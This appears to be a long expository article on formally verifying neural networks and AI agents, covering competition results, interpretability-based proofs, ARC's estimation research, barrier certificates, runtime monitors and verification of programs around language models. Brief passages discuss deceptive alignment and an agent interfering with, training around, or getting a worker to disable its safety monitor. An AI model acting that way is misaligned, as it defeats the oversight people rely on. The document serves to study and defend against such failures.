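This approach let Katz and colleagues handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Ladner and colleagues write that the original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. The competition now limits each of the 186 checks to 116 seconds.

Verification methods first became faster by giving up exactness. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), methods based on zonotopes and similar sets had by then handled networks with up to a million units in more than thirty layers. Most of that work was on the local robustness of image classifiers.

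The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN restores exactness through branch and bound. It builds on CROWN, which passes linear bounds through a network layer by layer. The "alpha" part tunes together the slopes of all the units' lower lines, such as the choice between α = 0 and α = 1 above.

The "beta" part makes use of splits. Suppose a verifier has shown that the output is at least x, and is working on the branch where x − 1 ≥ 0. Minimizing x over the original range from 0 to 2 gives 0, the same bound as before the split. But the verifier can subtract any non-negative multiple of x − 1 from the bound, which stays valid because the subtraction never raises it within the branch. Subtracting x − 1 itself leaves 1, so the output is at least 1 throughout the branch. The program tunes these multipliers in the same way as the slopes. It needs no separate linear solver for each branch and can process many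 branches at once on a graphics processor. Later additions tighten the bounds further and extend branching to functions other than ReLU.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each test consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the main track had 3,373 tests on 467 networks.

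| Tool | Tests solved | Share | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92.1% | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79.4% | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78.2% | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46.0% | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never branches. It found about 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. The more elaborate methods are therefore mainly useful for proving that a network satisfies a property.

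The networks and properties vary widely.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Property | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice stays acceptable throughout a range of encounters | 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | A sentence keeps its class when reworded | 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | An image keeps its label under small changes to every pixel | 200 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | An image keeps its label when one or more pixels change | 18 |
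| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | An image keeps its label under tiny changes to every pixel | 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16 is huge, but in its easiest tests only one pixel varies, so most units stay settled. The safeNLP networks are small because they classify sentences that a language model has already turned into lists of 30 numbers. Each proof covers a box around the numbers for one sentence and its generated rewordings. It doesn't cover the language model, which might place some other rewording outside the box.

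The winner's 93.8 per cent is a share of tests the entrants chose by vote, including many they had proposed themselves. Some proposers remove easy tests, and others choose time limits that make the tests feasible, so the figure doesn't estimate how often verification would succeed on a network from industry. It also includes tests solved by finding a counterexample, which shows that the network violates the property.

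The competition's "challenging certified training" benchmark shows more clearly what a user would get. It uses image classifiers trained so that verifiers can prove properties of them. One classifier correctly labels 57 per cent of unaltered test images. Alpha-beta-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct for 35 per cent of the images when each pixel may change by up to 8/255 of its range. Across six classifiers, it reached its limit of 1,000 seconds without an answer on 2,994 of 60,000 images. On one of the six, this happened for 14 per cent of the images.

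If the robot retrains itself each night and the warehouse installs the new network only after a successful proof, a good network may be rejected because the verifier ran out of time. This is unlikely for the braking network because it is small. A camera network would probably fail the check often, so its designers would have to train it with verification in mind.

Vibecheck, which came second, is largely the work of an AI system. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Verifiers in this competition don't have to supply proofs that a separate checker could examine, so when one reports that a property holds, users have to trust its code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The alpha-beta-CROWN team contributed a benchmark with hidden counterexamples to catch verifiers that falsely report that a property holds. The organisers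 eventually want to require a checkable proof with each such report. It would then not matter who wrote the verifier, just as it already doesn't matter who wrote a proof in Lean.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks. Their attention layers use exponentials and division, and they also multiply quantities that each depend on the input. Linear functions approximate such products badly, and interval arithmetic can bound them too loosely. For example, if a quantity is between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts its square between −1 and 1, although a square is never negative.

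The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, replaced one common component with a simpler one, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 1/255 of its range. Another benchmark uses image-generation networks with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, some of which have transformer layers, but only five inputs vary.

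Researchers have also worked on verifying language models. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes DeepT, a method for certifying transformers that process text. Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 proposal called ZonoGPT, which aims to extend zonotopes to GPT models. But *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), which reviews 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025, lists scaling to large models as an unsolved problem and language models as a subject for future work. The transformers in the public results from the 2026 competition are at least a million times smaller than a current language model.

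Even with much faster verifiers, it would be unclear what to prove. No one can write down the region X and the set Y for the useful claims about a language model, such as "it never helps with an attack". Two lines of research aim to prove properties broader than local robustness by using knowledge of how a particular network works.

### Proofs built from an explanation

Suppose a small transformer reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. One can prove how accurate it is by running it on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and counting the right answers. The result is exact, but each additional number in the input multiplies the number of runs by 64.

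In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs based on an explanation of the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's weights into an understandable algorithm. For this task, the transformer attends most to the largest number and then copies the number it attends to.

A proof can follow these two steps. For each possible largest number, it calculates how much attention the other numbers could draw away and how much they could disturb the output. It counts an input as correct only if the network would still output the largest number under the worst combination of disturbances. If the calculation only has to consider the numbers three at a time, it has 64³ cases, or about 262,000, 64 times fewer than before. However, the proof may reject inputs that the network gets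 right, because the worst disturbances from each source might never occur together. The proved accuracy is then lower than the true accuracy.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a verifier program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a lower bound on accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is still true but weaker, perhaps only "at least 0 per cent", so the method also measures how good an explanation is.

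Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 transformers trained on this kind of task. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds and seemed to require more understanding of the network. The bounds were tighter when the proof's explanation of the network was more faithful to what the network did. The same strategy could be run on networks trained from different random starting points. This would be valuable for a network that is retrained every night, as long as retraining preserved the mechanism that the proof describes.

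In a 2024 follow-up, Wilson Wu and others studied networks that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. Their proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. It ran in about a third of the time needed to check every input, which is a modest speedup on a toy task. They could get no useful guarantee from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, although those explanations had seemed convincing. This is a strong argument for testing explanations by trying to build proofs from them.

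The main obstacle to larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for every weight, and what it leaves out looks like noise. A proof must allow for the largest error this noise could cause. If 100 leftover terms could each shift an output by 0.01 in either direction, the worst case is a shift of 1, but the typical shift is only about 0.1 if their signs are unrelated. Over several layers, this gap widens until the bound is useless. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace the worst-case guarantee with a heuristic one for the typical case.

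### Estimates that give up proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit organisation, has worked on such heuristic estimates for several years. Its methods use a network's weights to predict its average behaviour, or the probability of a rare output, without running it on sample inputs. They treat quantities as independent, or as having a simple distribution, unless there is a known reason not to. The resulting estimates are supported by reasons but are not guaranteed to be accurate.

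The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's account from 2026, uses a problem about prime factors to show how ARC's estimator differs from sampling. Every number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and the problem is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 100 numbers and finds that 60 score +1 and 40 score −1, for a total of 20. Sampling divides this total by 100 and estimates 0.2. ARC's estimator treats the unchecked numbers as balancing out, so it divides the total by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000002. The true average is very close to zero, so ARC's estimate is much more accurate here.

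ARC calls its approach "mechanistic" because it never relies on unseen behaviour resembling behaviour already seen. ARC avoids this assumption mainly because of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training and testing but would act differently elsewhere. Samples of its behaviour would all look good, so researchers could find the problem only by examining the weights.

According to *ARC progress update*, ARC has concentrated since 2025 on beating random sampling. Its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that for any type of network with random weights, and any desired precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

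The two-unit network illustrates this. Suppose x now follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of relu(x) has a formula, which gives 0.399, and the same formula for a shifted normal distribution gives 0.083 for relu(x − 1). The average of f is therefore 0.316. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.004.

In deeper networks, the outputs of the first layer no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the formula doesn't apply to the next layer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, therefore track quantities called cumulants from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants describe how much values vary and move together. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure the departure from a bell curve. Tracking more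 cumulants takes more computation and usually makes the estimate more accurate.

Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs less computation than sampling for networks of fixed depth with random weights, if the required error is small enough. The advantage is a factor proportional to the number of units per layer. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU, with 256 units per layer. When computation is measured in arithmetic operations, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. However, the unoptimised programs often take longer to run than sampling.

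The results for rare events matter most for safety. An event with a probability of one in 570,000 will almost certainly not occur in a sample of 5,695 inputs, so sampling gives almost no information about its probability. With a similar amount of computation, the estimator's typical error at such probabilities was below 30 per cent. The estimator still outperformed the tested alternatives at probabilities nearly as low as one in 57 million.

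A heuristic estimate like this can be badly wrong for a particular network, because its accuracy is an average over random weights. A proof about the braking network holds for that network even if its weights are unusual. A regulator who accepted a heuristic estimate for a requirement such as "the chance of a collision is below one in a million" would need further reason to believe the network was not one of the exceptions.

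Every trained network is to some degree an exception to results about random networks, because training selects weights for what they do. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that its method relies on random weights, and compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes earlier experiments on estimating how often small trained transformers would produce a particular rare word. Methods that used the model's internals beat ordinary sampling, but the best of them, importance sampling, still required running the model on inputs chosen to make the rare word more likely.

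ARC hopes to handle trained networks by giving its estimators "advice" about the structure that training has created, and updating that advice at every training step. Studying only the finished weights might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would reveal, and a network's weights could in principle obscure its mechanism in the same way. Watching the structure form during training might avoid this problem. The researcher concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of the process, and that it has barely begun to work on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot.

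The newest results extend the approach to other random problems. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports estimators that are competitive with sampling on tasks such as counting the solutions of random 3-SAT formulas. ARC has also opened a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its estimators for random networks.

Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead ARC, describes the programme in *returning to arc* as two bets. The first is that everything a trained network does has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete at about 10 per cent. If the approach is going to fail,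 he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

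## Proving properties of the network acting in its environment

A network verifier can show that every input in a given range produces an acceptable output. But when the network controls a machine, each output moves the machine and changes the next input, so a series of individually acceptable outputs can still end in a crash.

Suppose a robot's steering network has to turn the robot whenever an obstacle is straight ahead, and a verifier proves that it does. The robot meets an obstacle and turns left. The obstacle is now slightly to its right, where the specification requires nothing, and the network steers the robot back to its original course. The obstacle is then straight ahead again, but closer. The robot can weave like this until it hits the obstacle, without violating the specification.

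A claim about the network alone is called "open-loop". A closed-loop claim is about the network and its environment acting on each other over time, so proving it requires both facts about the network and a model of how the environment changes.

### From metres to network inputs

A statement such as "The car is within 3 metres of the centre of the road" describes the physical world, while a network verifier works with lists of numbers that designers have usually rescaled. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the two.

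Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. At each step the wind's push changes by at most 1 metre, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. The network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The car stays on the road if, for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25,

|c + 2x − y| < 1.25.

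If nothing changed between steps, the car would repeat its last move, so its next position would be twice its current position minus its previous one. The network's correction adds c to this, and the wind adds up to 1 metre. The expression c + 2x − y estimates the next position before the wind's addition. Its error is up to 0.75 metres because it uses the current sensor reading twice and the previous one once. The car's next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre. The same argument applies at every later step.

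However, the designers rescale each reading from metres before the network receives it, so that −4 becomes 0 and 4 becomes 1. For the rescaled readings x′ and y′, the verifier has to consider inputs from 0.09375 to 0.90625 and show that c + 16x′ − 8y′ stays between 2.75 and 5.25. If an engineer wrote this rescaled specification by hand and mistakenly assumed a scale from −5 to 5, the proof could be correct without establishing anything useful about the car.

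Daggitt and colleagues divide the proof into three claims. First, any controller that meets the requirement in metres keeps the car on the road, which they prove in the proof assistant Agda. Second, any network that meets the rescaled requirement also meets the one in metres. Third, the trained network meets the rescaled requirement, which a network verifier has to check.

In the Vehicle language, an engineer writes the requirement once, in metres, along with the rescaling. The compiler turns it into queries for the verifier, a training objective that pushes the network towards meeting the requirement, and a statement that Agda can use. Without Vehicle, engineers have to write the requirement separately for each tool and check informally that the versions agree.

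The division also helps with retraining, because only the claim about the trained network needs a new proof. *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard in which Vehicle stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the verified network and compares it with the current network whenever someone checks the proof.

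### Reachable sets

The most direct way to prove a closed-loop claim is to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach from its permitted starting states. The system is safe if this set contains no unsafe state.

A larger robot might carry goods between buildings at 10 metres per second. Its network makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and brakes if the gap to an obstacle is 12 metres or less. If the gap is now between 12.5 and 13.5 metres, it will be between 11.5 and 12.5 metres at the next decision. The network then brakes in the lower half of that range and carries on in the upper half, so the verifier has to follow two sets. After many decisions there may be thousands of sets. The verifier can merge some of them to save work, at the risk of false alarms.

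The calculation covers only the steps the verifier works through, unless the sets stop reaching new states. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) write in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that the resulting guarantees typically last for seconds, whereas a car's cruise control must stay safe for the whole trip.

A verifier can also work backwards from the unsafe states. It finds every state that could lead to them in one step, then repeats the search from those states. If it finds no new states and has not reached a permitted starting state, the system is safe.

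### Barrier certificates

A certificate avoids following the motion step by step. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to each state and satisfies three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 in every permitted starting state.
- B > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B never increases as the system moves.

B starts at or below zero and never rises, so it never exceeds zero and the system never enters an unsafe state. This proof holds for all time and doesn't require solving the equations of motion.

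*Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) credits barrier certificates to Prajna and colleagues. The condition on the motion is stricter than necessary. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) requires only that B be falling wherever it equals zero, which is enough to stop the system from crossing into the region where B is positive. But the stricter condition makes the search for a certificate easier, since any weighted average of two certificates that satisfy it is also a certificate.

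The 10-metre-per-second robot has a simple certificate. Its brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond and then slow it by at least 5 metres per second each second. It covers 1 metre during the delay and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking, so it needs 11 metres to stop. Let d be the gap, v the speed, and s the time left until the brakes act. Then

B = v²/10 + vs − d

is the distance the robot still needs minus the distance it has.

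When the network orders the robot to brake, v is at most 10 and s is 0.1, so B is at most 11 − d, which is zero or less if the gap is at least 11 metres. If the robot has hit the obstacle, d is negative and B is positive. (A robot that stops just as it touches the obstacle counts as safe, which keeps the formula short.) During the delay, vs and d both fall at the rate v, so B doesn't change. While the brakes act, v²/10 falls at a rate of at least v and d falls at the rate v, so B doesn't rise. All three conditions therefore hold.

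The certificate requires the order to brake to come while the gap is at least 11 metres. The robot covers up to 1 metre between decisions, so with a perfect distance sensor the network meets this requirement if it brakes at every gap of 12 metres or less, which a network verifier can check.

Suppose a wet floor halves the braking to 2.5 metres per second each second. The robot now needs 1 + 20 = 21 metres to stop. While it brakes, v²/10 falls only half as fast as d, so B rises and the old proof no longer applies. The engineers could replace v²/10 with v²/5, which restores the condition on the motion, but B then equals 10 when braking starts with an 11-metre gap. The robot would then hit the obstacle at about 7 metres per second.

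A failed search for a certificate doesn't show that a system is unsafe. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* points out that the search usually covers only functions of a particular form, such as polynomials, and a suitable function of another form may exist. On the wet floor, an 11-metre gap can lead to a crash, so no certificate of any form could exist for that gap.

### Certificates for other claims

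Barrier certificates developed from Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system settles at a target. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every path the system can take towards it. Suppose a robot x metres from its charger approaches it at x metres per second. The function x² then decreases at the rate 2x², which is positive whenever x is not zero, so the robot gets arbitrarily close to the charger.

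When the motion is partly random, a certificate can prove an upper bound on the probability of harm. It uses a supermartingale, a quantity whose average next value is never higher than its current value. Suppose each step takes a robot 10 centimetres towards the edge of a loading dock with probability 1/3 and 10 centimetres away from it with probability 2/3. Let M = 1/2ᵏ, where k is the number of steps between the robot and the edge. A step towards the edge doubles M and a step away halves it, so the average next value of M is (1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2) × M = M.

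At the edge, M is 1. If the robot starts 2 metres away, M starts at 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. The chance that the robot ever reaches the edge is no higher than this, because M is never negative and a higher chance would push its average above the starting value. But the result depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If each step is equally likely to go either way, the robot is certain to reach the edge eventually.

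Finding a certificate by hand is difficult when a system has many variables, but a neural network can be trained to propose one. Training penalises violations of the certificate's conditions at sample states, and a checker then searches all states for a violation. If it finds one, that state is added to the training sample and the process repeats. If the checker is sound, a bad proposal does no harm beyond wasting time, as with proofs written by language models.

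A small program can check a certificate that is a simple polynomial, but a certificate that is a large network requires a network verifier that can also handle the equations of motion. Teuber and colleagues reported in 2024 that, for continuous motion, researchers had verified learned certificates only for controllers with a single linear layer.

### The ACAS Xu networks in flight

Reluplex checked open-loop properties of the prototype ACAS Xu networks, each of which concerned a single piece of advice. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) asked whether the networks prevent collisions.

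The assumptions favoured the networks. The other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft follows each order immediately. A "collision" means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

Bak and Tran rounded each position, speed and heading before passing it to the networks. Each region of states then produced only a limited number of inputs, so they could run the networks on all of them instead of analysing the weights. They divided the possible collisions into about 1.27 million sets and worked backwards from each, one second at a time.

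The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying those cases without rounding also produced collisions. In one, the protected aircraft was already leaving the other's path when the networks turned it back. Another followed a sudden change from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the other aircraft's bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Those bearings are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. This failure at the embedding gap occurred in a system that many teams had studied.

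They then tried narrower conditions. With the protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the system safe in 32 minutes by checking 3.7 million cases. The proof applies only if the system rounds its inputs, so an operator would have to add that rounding. At 964 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system.

Random simulation found far fewer kinds of failure than the backward search. For aircraft starting at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 17 collisions. Even in 150 million encounters, no aircraft that collided under the networks' guidance was flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a case at 882. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, 1.5 million simulations produced an average of 0.07 collisions.

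### Later work on collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues proved closed-loop safety without a time limit for some networks that give vertical advice. They began with a "control envelope", a rule that lists the actions allowed in each state. For the 10-metre-per-second robot, the envelope might be "always allow braking, and allow carrying on only if the gap is more than 12 metres".

Other researchers had already proved that an envelope for aircraft was safe, using differential dynamic logic, which combines reasoning about programs with reasoning about physical motion. The remaining step was to show that the network always picks an action inside the envelope. This is an open-loop claim, but it can contain terms such as v², which most network verifiers don't accept, so Teuber and colleagues built a verifier that does.

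The analysis covered eight networks, one for each previous piece of advice, with the other aircraft in level flight. It left out the advice "clear of conflict". The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one case, the system told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and then to descend at least that fast, which led to a near mid-air collision 6 seconds later. Even the two safe networks failed when the other aircraft could also climb or descend.

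The networks have only 270 units each, but the results cover the full range of inputs for level flight. Teuber and colleagues also trained an airship controller that performed very well on average, but found that it was unsafe in large parts of its input range because of unlikely gusts.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, test networks meant to compress a table of advice too large for an aircraft's memory. They run a network on every entry in simplified versions of the table and store the entries it gets wrong in a small lookup table, which the system consults first. Their networks reproduced at least 97 per cent of the entries. The combined system was nearly a thousand times smaller than the full table for horizontal advice, and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

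The combination matches the table at every listed input by construction. Between those inputs, the guarantee depends on how the system rounds. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the table, not safety, which matters because, according to Teuber and colleagues, earlier researchers had shown that the original ACAS X proposal was itself unsafe.

### Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

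*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for checking during operation whether a proof still applies. A monitor tests the controller's decisions and the physical motion against conditions derived from the verified model. The method also produces a proof that a run meeting these conditions is safe.

For the robot, a monitor would allow "carry on" only if the gap is more than 12 metres. If the network output "carry on" at 11.5 metres, the monitor would replace the command with "brake" before it reached the wheels. The network could then be too large to verify, or could change every night, without affecting this part of the guarantee. A second check would compare successive speeds, which should fall by at least 0.5 metres per second in each tenth of a second once the brakes act. If the speed fell by less, the robot would no longer be behaving like the model, and a fallback controller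 would take over.

A Simplex architecture combines a capable but unverified controller with a monitor and a simpler verified controller. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex, unlike earlier Simplex monitors, proves its monitors correct and also checks the physical model.

A runtime monitor must detect danger before the system violates its requirement. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) gives the example of a car that must keep at least 1 foot from other cars. By the time the gap is 1 foot, a collision may be unavoidable, so the monitor has to compare the gap with the stopping distance. Unlike ordinary software, which can sometimes stop or undo an operation after an error, a moving car can't go back and try something else.

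### Detecting a false assumption in time

Whether a monitor can act before harm occurs depends on which assumption fails. It can check a command before the command takes effect, but it can detect a false assumption about the physics only from the machine's motion, and by then the machine may have no safe action left.

Suppose the robot orders braking at 11 metres on the wet floor. The brakes begin to act at 10 metres. A tenth of a second later the speed is 9.75 metres per second instead of 9.5, so the monitor detects the problem. The gap is now 9 metres, but the robot needs 19 metres to stop, and its brakes are already fully on. It crashes about a second after the alarm. A separate emergency brake could still prevent the crash, but only if it slowed the robot by at least 5.3 metres per second each second on the same wet floor.

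Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can restore safety if it intervenes at the start of the violation and the motion then follows the model. ModelPlex's guarantee for fallback actions also requires a limit on how far reality can depart from the model. In the wet-floor case, the engineers would need to know in advance that braking never drops below 2.5. They could then have used that figure in the original proof, but braking would have had to start much earlier every time.

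A better option is to test an assumption while the robot still has time to respond. The robot could brake briefly at the start of each journey and measure how quickly it slows. If the result were 2.5 metres per second squared, it could limit itself to 7 metres per second, at which it needs 10.5 metres to stop. But a test on dry concrete doesn't measure how well the robot would brake in a puddle around the corner, so it would also need a sensor to examine the floor ahead.

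A monitor can't detect some false assumptions from its own data. If heat makes the distance sensor always read 0.3 metres too high, the differences between successive readings are still correct. The speed and braking calculated from them therefore fit the model, even though the true gap is always smaller than the sensor reading. A monitor can allow for sensor errors up to a known limit, but it needs an independent measurement to detect an error beyond that limit.

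### When the agent can affect its monitor

A proof about a monitor assumes that the monitor receives its readings on time and that its commands reach the brakes. An embedded agent may be able to interfere with both. If the robot's planning software shares a processor with the monitor, a difficult plan could delay a check by half a second, during which the robot travels 5 metres.

Learning makes the problem worse. Suppose the nightly retraining rewards fast deliveries and penalises every stop that the monitor triggers. It will then favour any behaviour that avoids those stops. Some of this will be safer driving, but some may be driving in conditions where the sensor reads too high. Alarms would fall in either case, so fewer alarms are poor evidence of safety once the agent has trained against the monitor. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the training signal depends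 on the alarms.

Engineers therefore have to include the monitor in the system they verify. They need to prove that no action available to the agent can change the monitor's code, delay the monitor, cut its power or alter its readings beyond the allowed error. This is much easier to prove if the monitor has its own processor, its own sensor and a direct connection to the brakes. VeriPhy, a set of tools by Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), can produce verified programs for the monitor and controller, which leaves the physical model as the main assumption to check.

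Separation cannot remove all influence, because the robot's movements determine what any sensor on it detects. The proof therefore has to hold for every movement the agent could choose, including ones unusual for a delivery. The proof is also weaker if the agent can persuade a worker to switch the monitor off, because it then depends on an assumption about how the worker will behave.

### Programs around language models

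A language-model agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests to use tools, such as searching files or sending payments. The program is far easier to verify than the model. If every payment must pass through one piece of code that first checks for a person's approval, engineers can prove that the agent never sends an unapproved payment by that route, whatever text the model produces. A monitor that intercepts the robot's commands provides the same kind of protection.

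*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines such requirements for systems in which a main agent divides a task among other agents and tools. It lists 31 properties in temporal logic, 17 for the main agent and 14 for the stages of each sub-task. For example, one property is that the main agent uses only tools that have passed validation, and another is that every user request eventually gets a response.

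These specifications have not been proved for working software. Allegrini and colleagues leave it to future work to derive models from real code and check the properties against them. They also assume that the validation module works correctly. In their example of a financial planner, a proof could show that the system calculates the risk before it invests, but not that the language model calculates the risk correctly or understands what the user wants.

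The properties themselves also need checking, because two of them conflict. One allows the system to dispatch a sub-task only if its previous state was "ready". The other requires a sub-task in the state "retry scheduled" to go straight to dispatch if the retry policy permits. Both can hold only in a system that never permits a retry. A model checker would expose the conflict if both properties were checked on a system with retries.

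AgentGuard (Koohestani, 2025) records an agent's actions and uses them to build a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action. A probabilistic model checker then calculates quantities such as the chance that the agent will finish its task and the expected number of steps. In an illustration with RepairAgent, which fixes bugs, the agent searches the code 75 per cent of the time after forming a hypothesis and looks for similar function calls the other 25 per cent. If the expected number of steps becomes very high, AgentGuard can warn a person or stop the agent.

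The calculation is exact for the learned model, but the model is only an estimate of the agent. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in one of every 1,000 runs on average. There is about a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 recorded runs contain no such deletion. In that case, a model built from observed frequencies would give the deletion a probability of zero, and the model checker would report that it never happens. Koohestani acknowledges that runtime verification proves nothing about unobserved paths. Developers also have to define the states by hand, so AgentGuard may assign the same state to two situations in which the language model acts very differently.

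In their research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that large models should not directly control machines such as self-driving cars. The models would instead describe the scene and suggest plans in an explicit format that other programs could check. The researchers accept that the language model will remain largely unverified. Engineers would prove properties of the formats, the monitors and the fallback controller.

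Under this plan, each large model comes with a contract that states when it should work and what conditions its output should satisfy. A vision model might have to output where a pedestrian is, how uncertain that estimate is, and a signal when it can't determine this. Zheng and colleagues say that such a contract is not a guarantee in itself. As with the warehouse robot's camera network, tests can estimate how often a model meets its contract under known conditions, but there is still no method for proving that a large model meets it in every situation its own actions may lead to.

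## When an agent uses proofs to choose its own actions

So far, a person or a separate program has proved things about the agent. A more advanced warehouse robot could write proofs about its own actions. Before each move, it would search for proofs of statements such as "if I take the left aisle, the delivery takes four minutes", and then choose the move with the best proven result. This design can lead the robot to a bad choice even when its reasoning contains no mistake, because the robot's own move is one of the facts its proofs are about.

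### Löb's theorem

The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can describe their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can do this because proofs are strings of symbols, which numbers can encode. In this section, □P means "the system has a proof of P", not "P holds at every moment" as in temporal logic.

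Löb's theorem states that if the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P. With ⊢ for "the system proves", this is

if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

Anyone who trusts the system believes □P → P ("if P has a proof, then P") for every P, but the system can prove this only when it can also prove P. For example, if it could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", it could also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety*. The same limit affects trust in successors and assistants. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may act only on what it has proved, and so must recheck every line of an assistant's proof.

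The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P". Suppose the system can prove □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L has a proof. Then "if L has a proof, then P" also has a proof, because that is what L means.
2. "L has a proof" has a proof too, since the system can check the proof of L.
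3. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of P. So if L has a proof, P has a proof.
4. By the starting assumption, if P has a proof, P is true. So if L has a proof, P is true.
5. Step 4 is the sentence L, so the system has now proved L.
6. L therefore has a proof, and by step 4, P is true.

The argument uses only a few basic rules about provability, which other notions also obey. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. For example, these logics usually assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows this. By Löb's argument, the agent would then know every statement, including the false ones.

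### The five-and-ten problem

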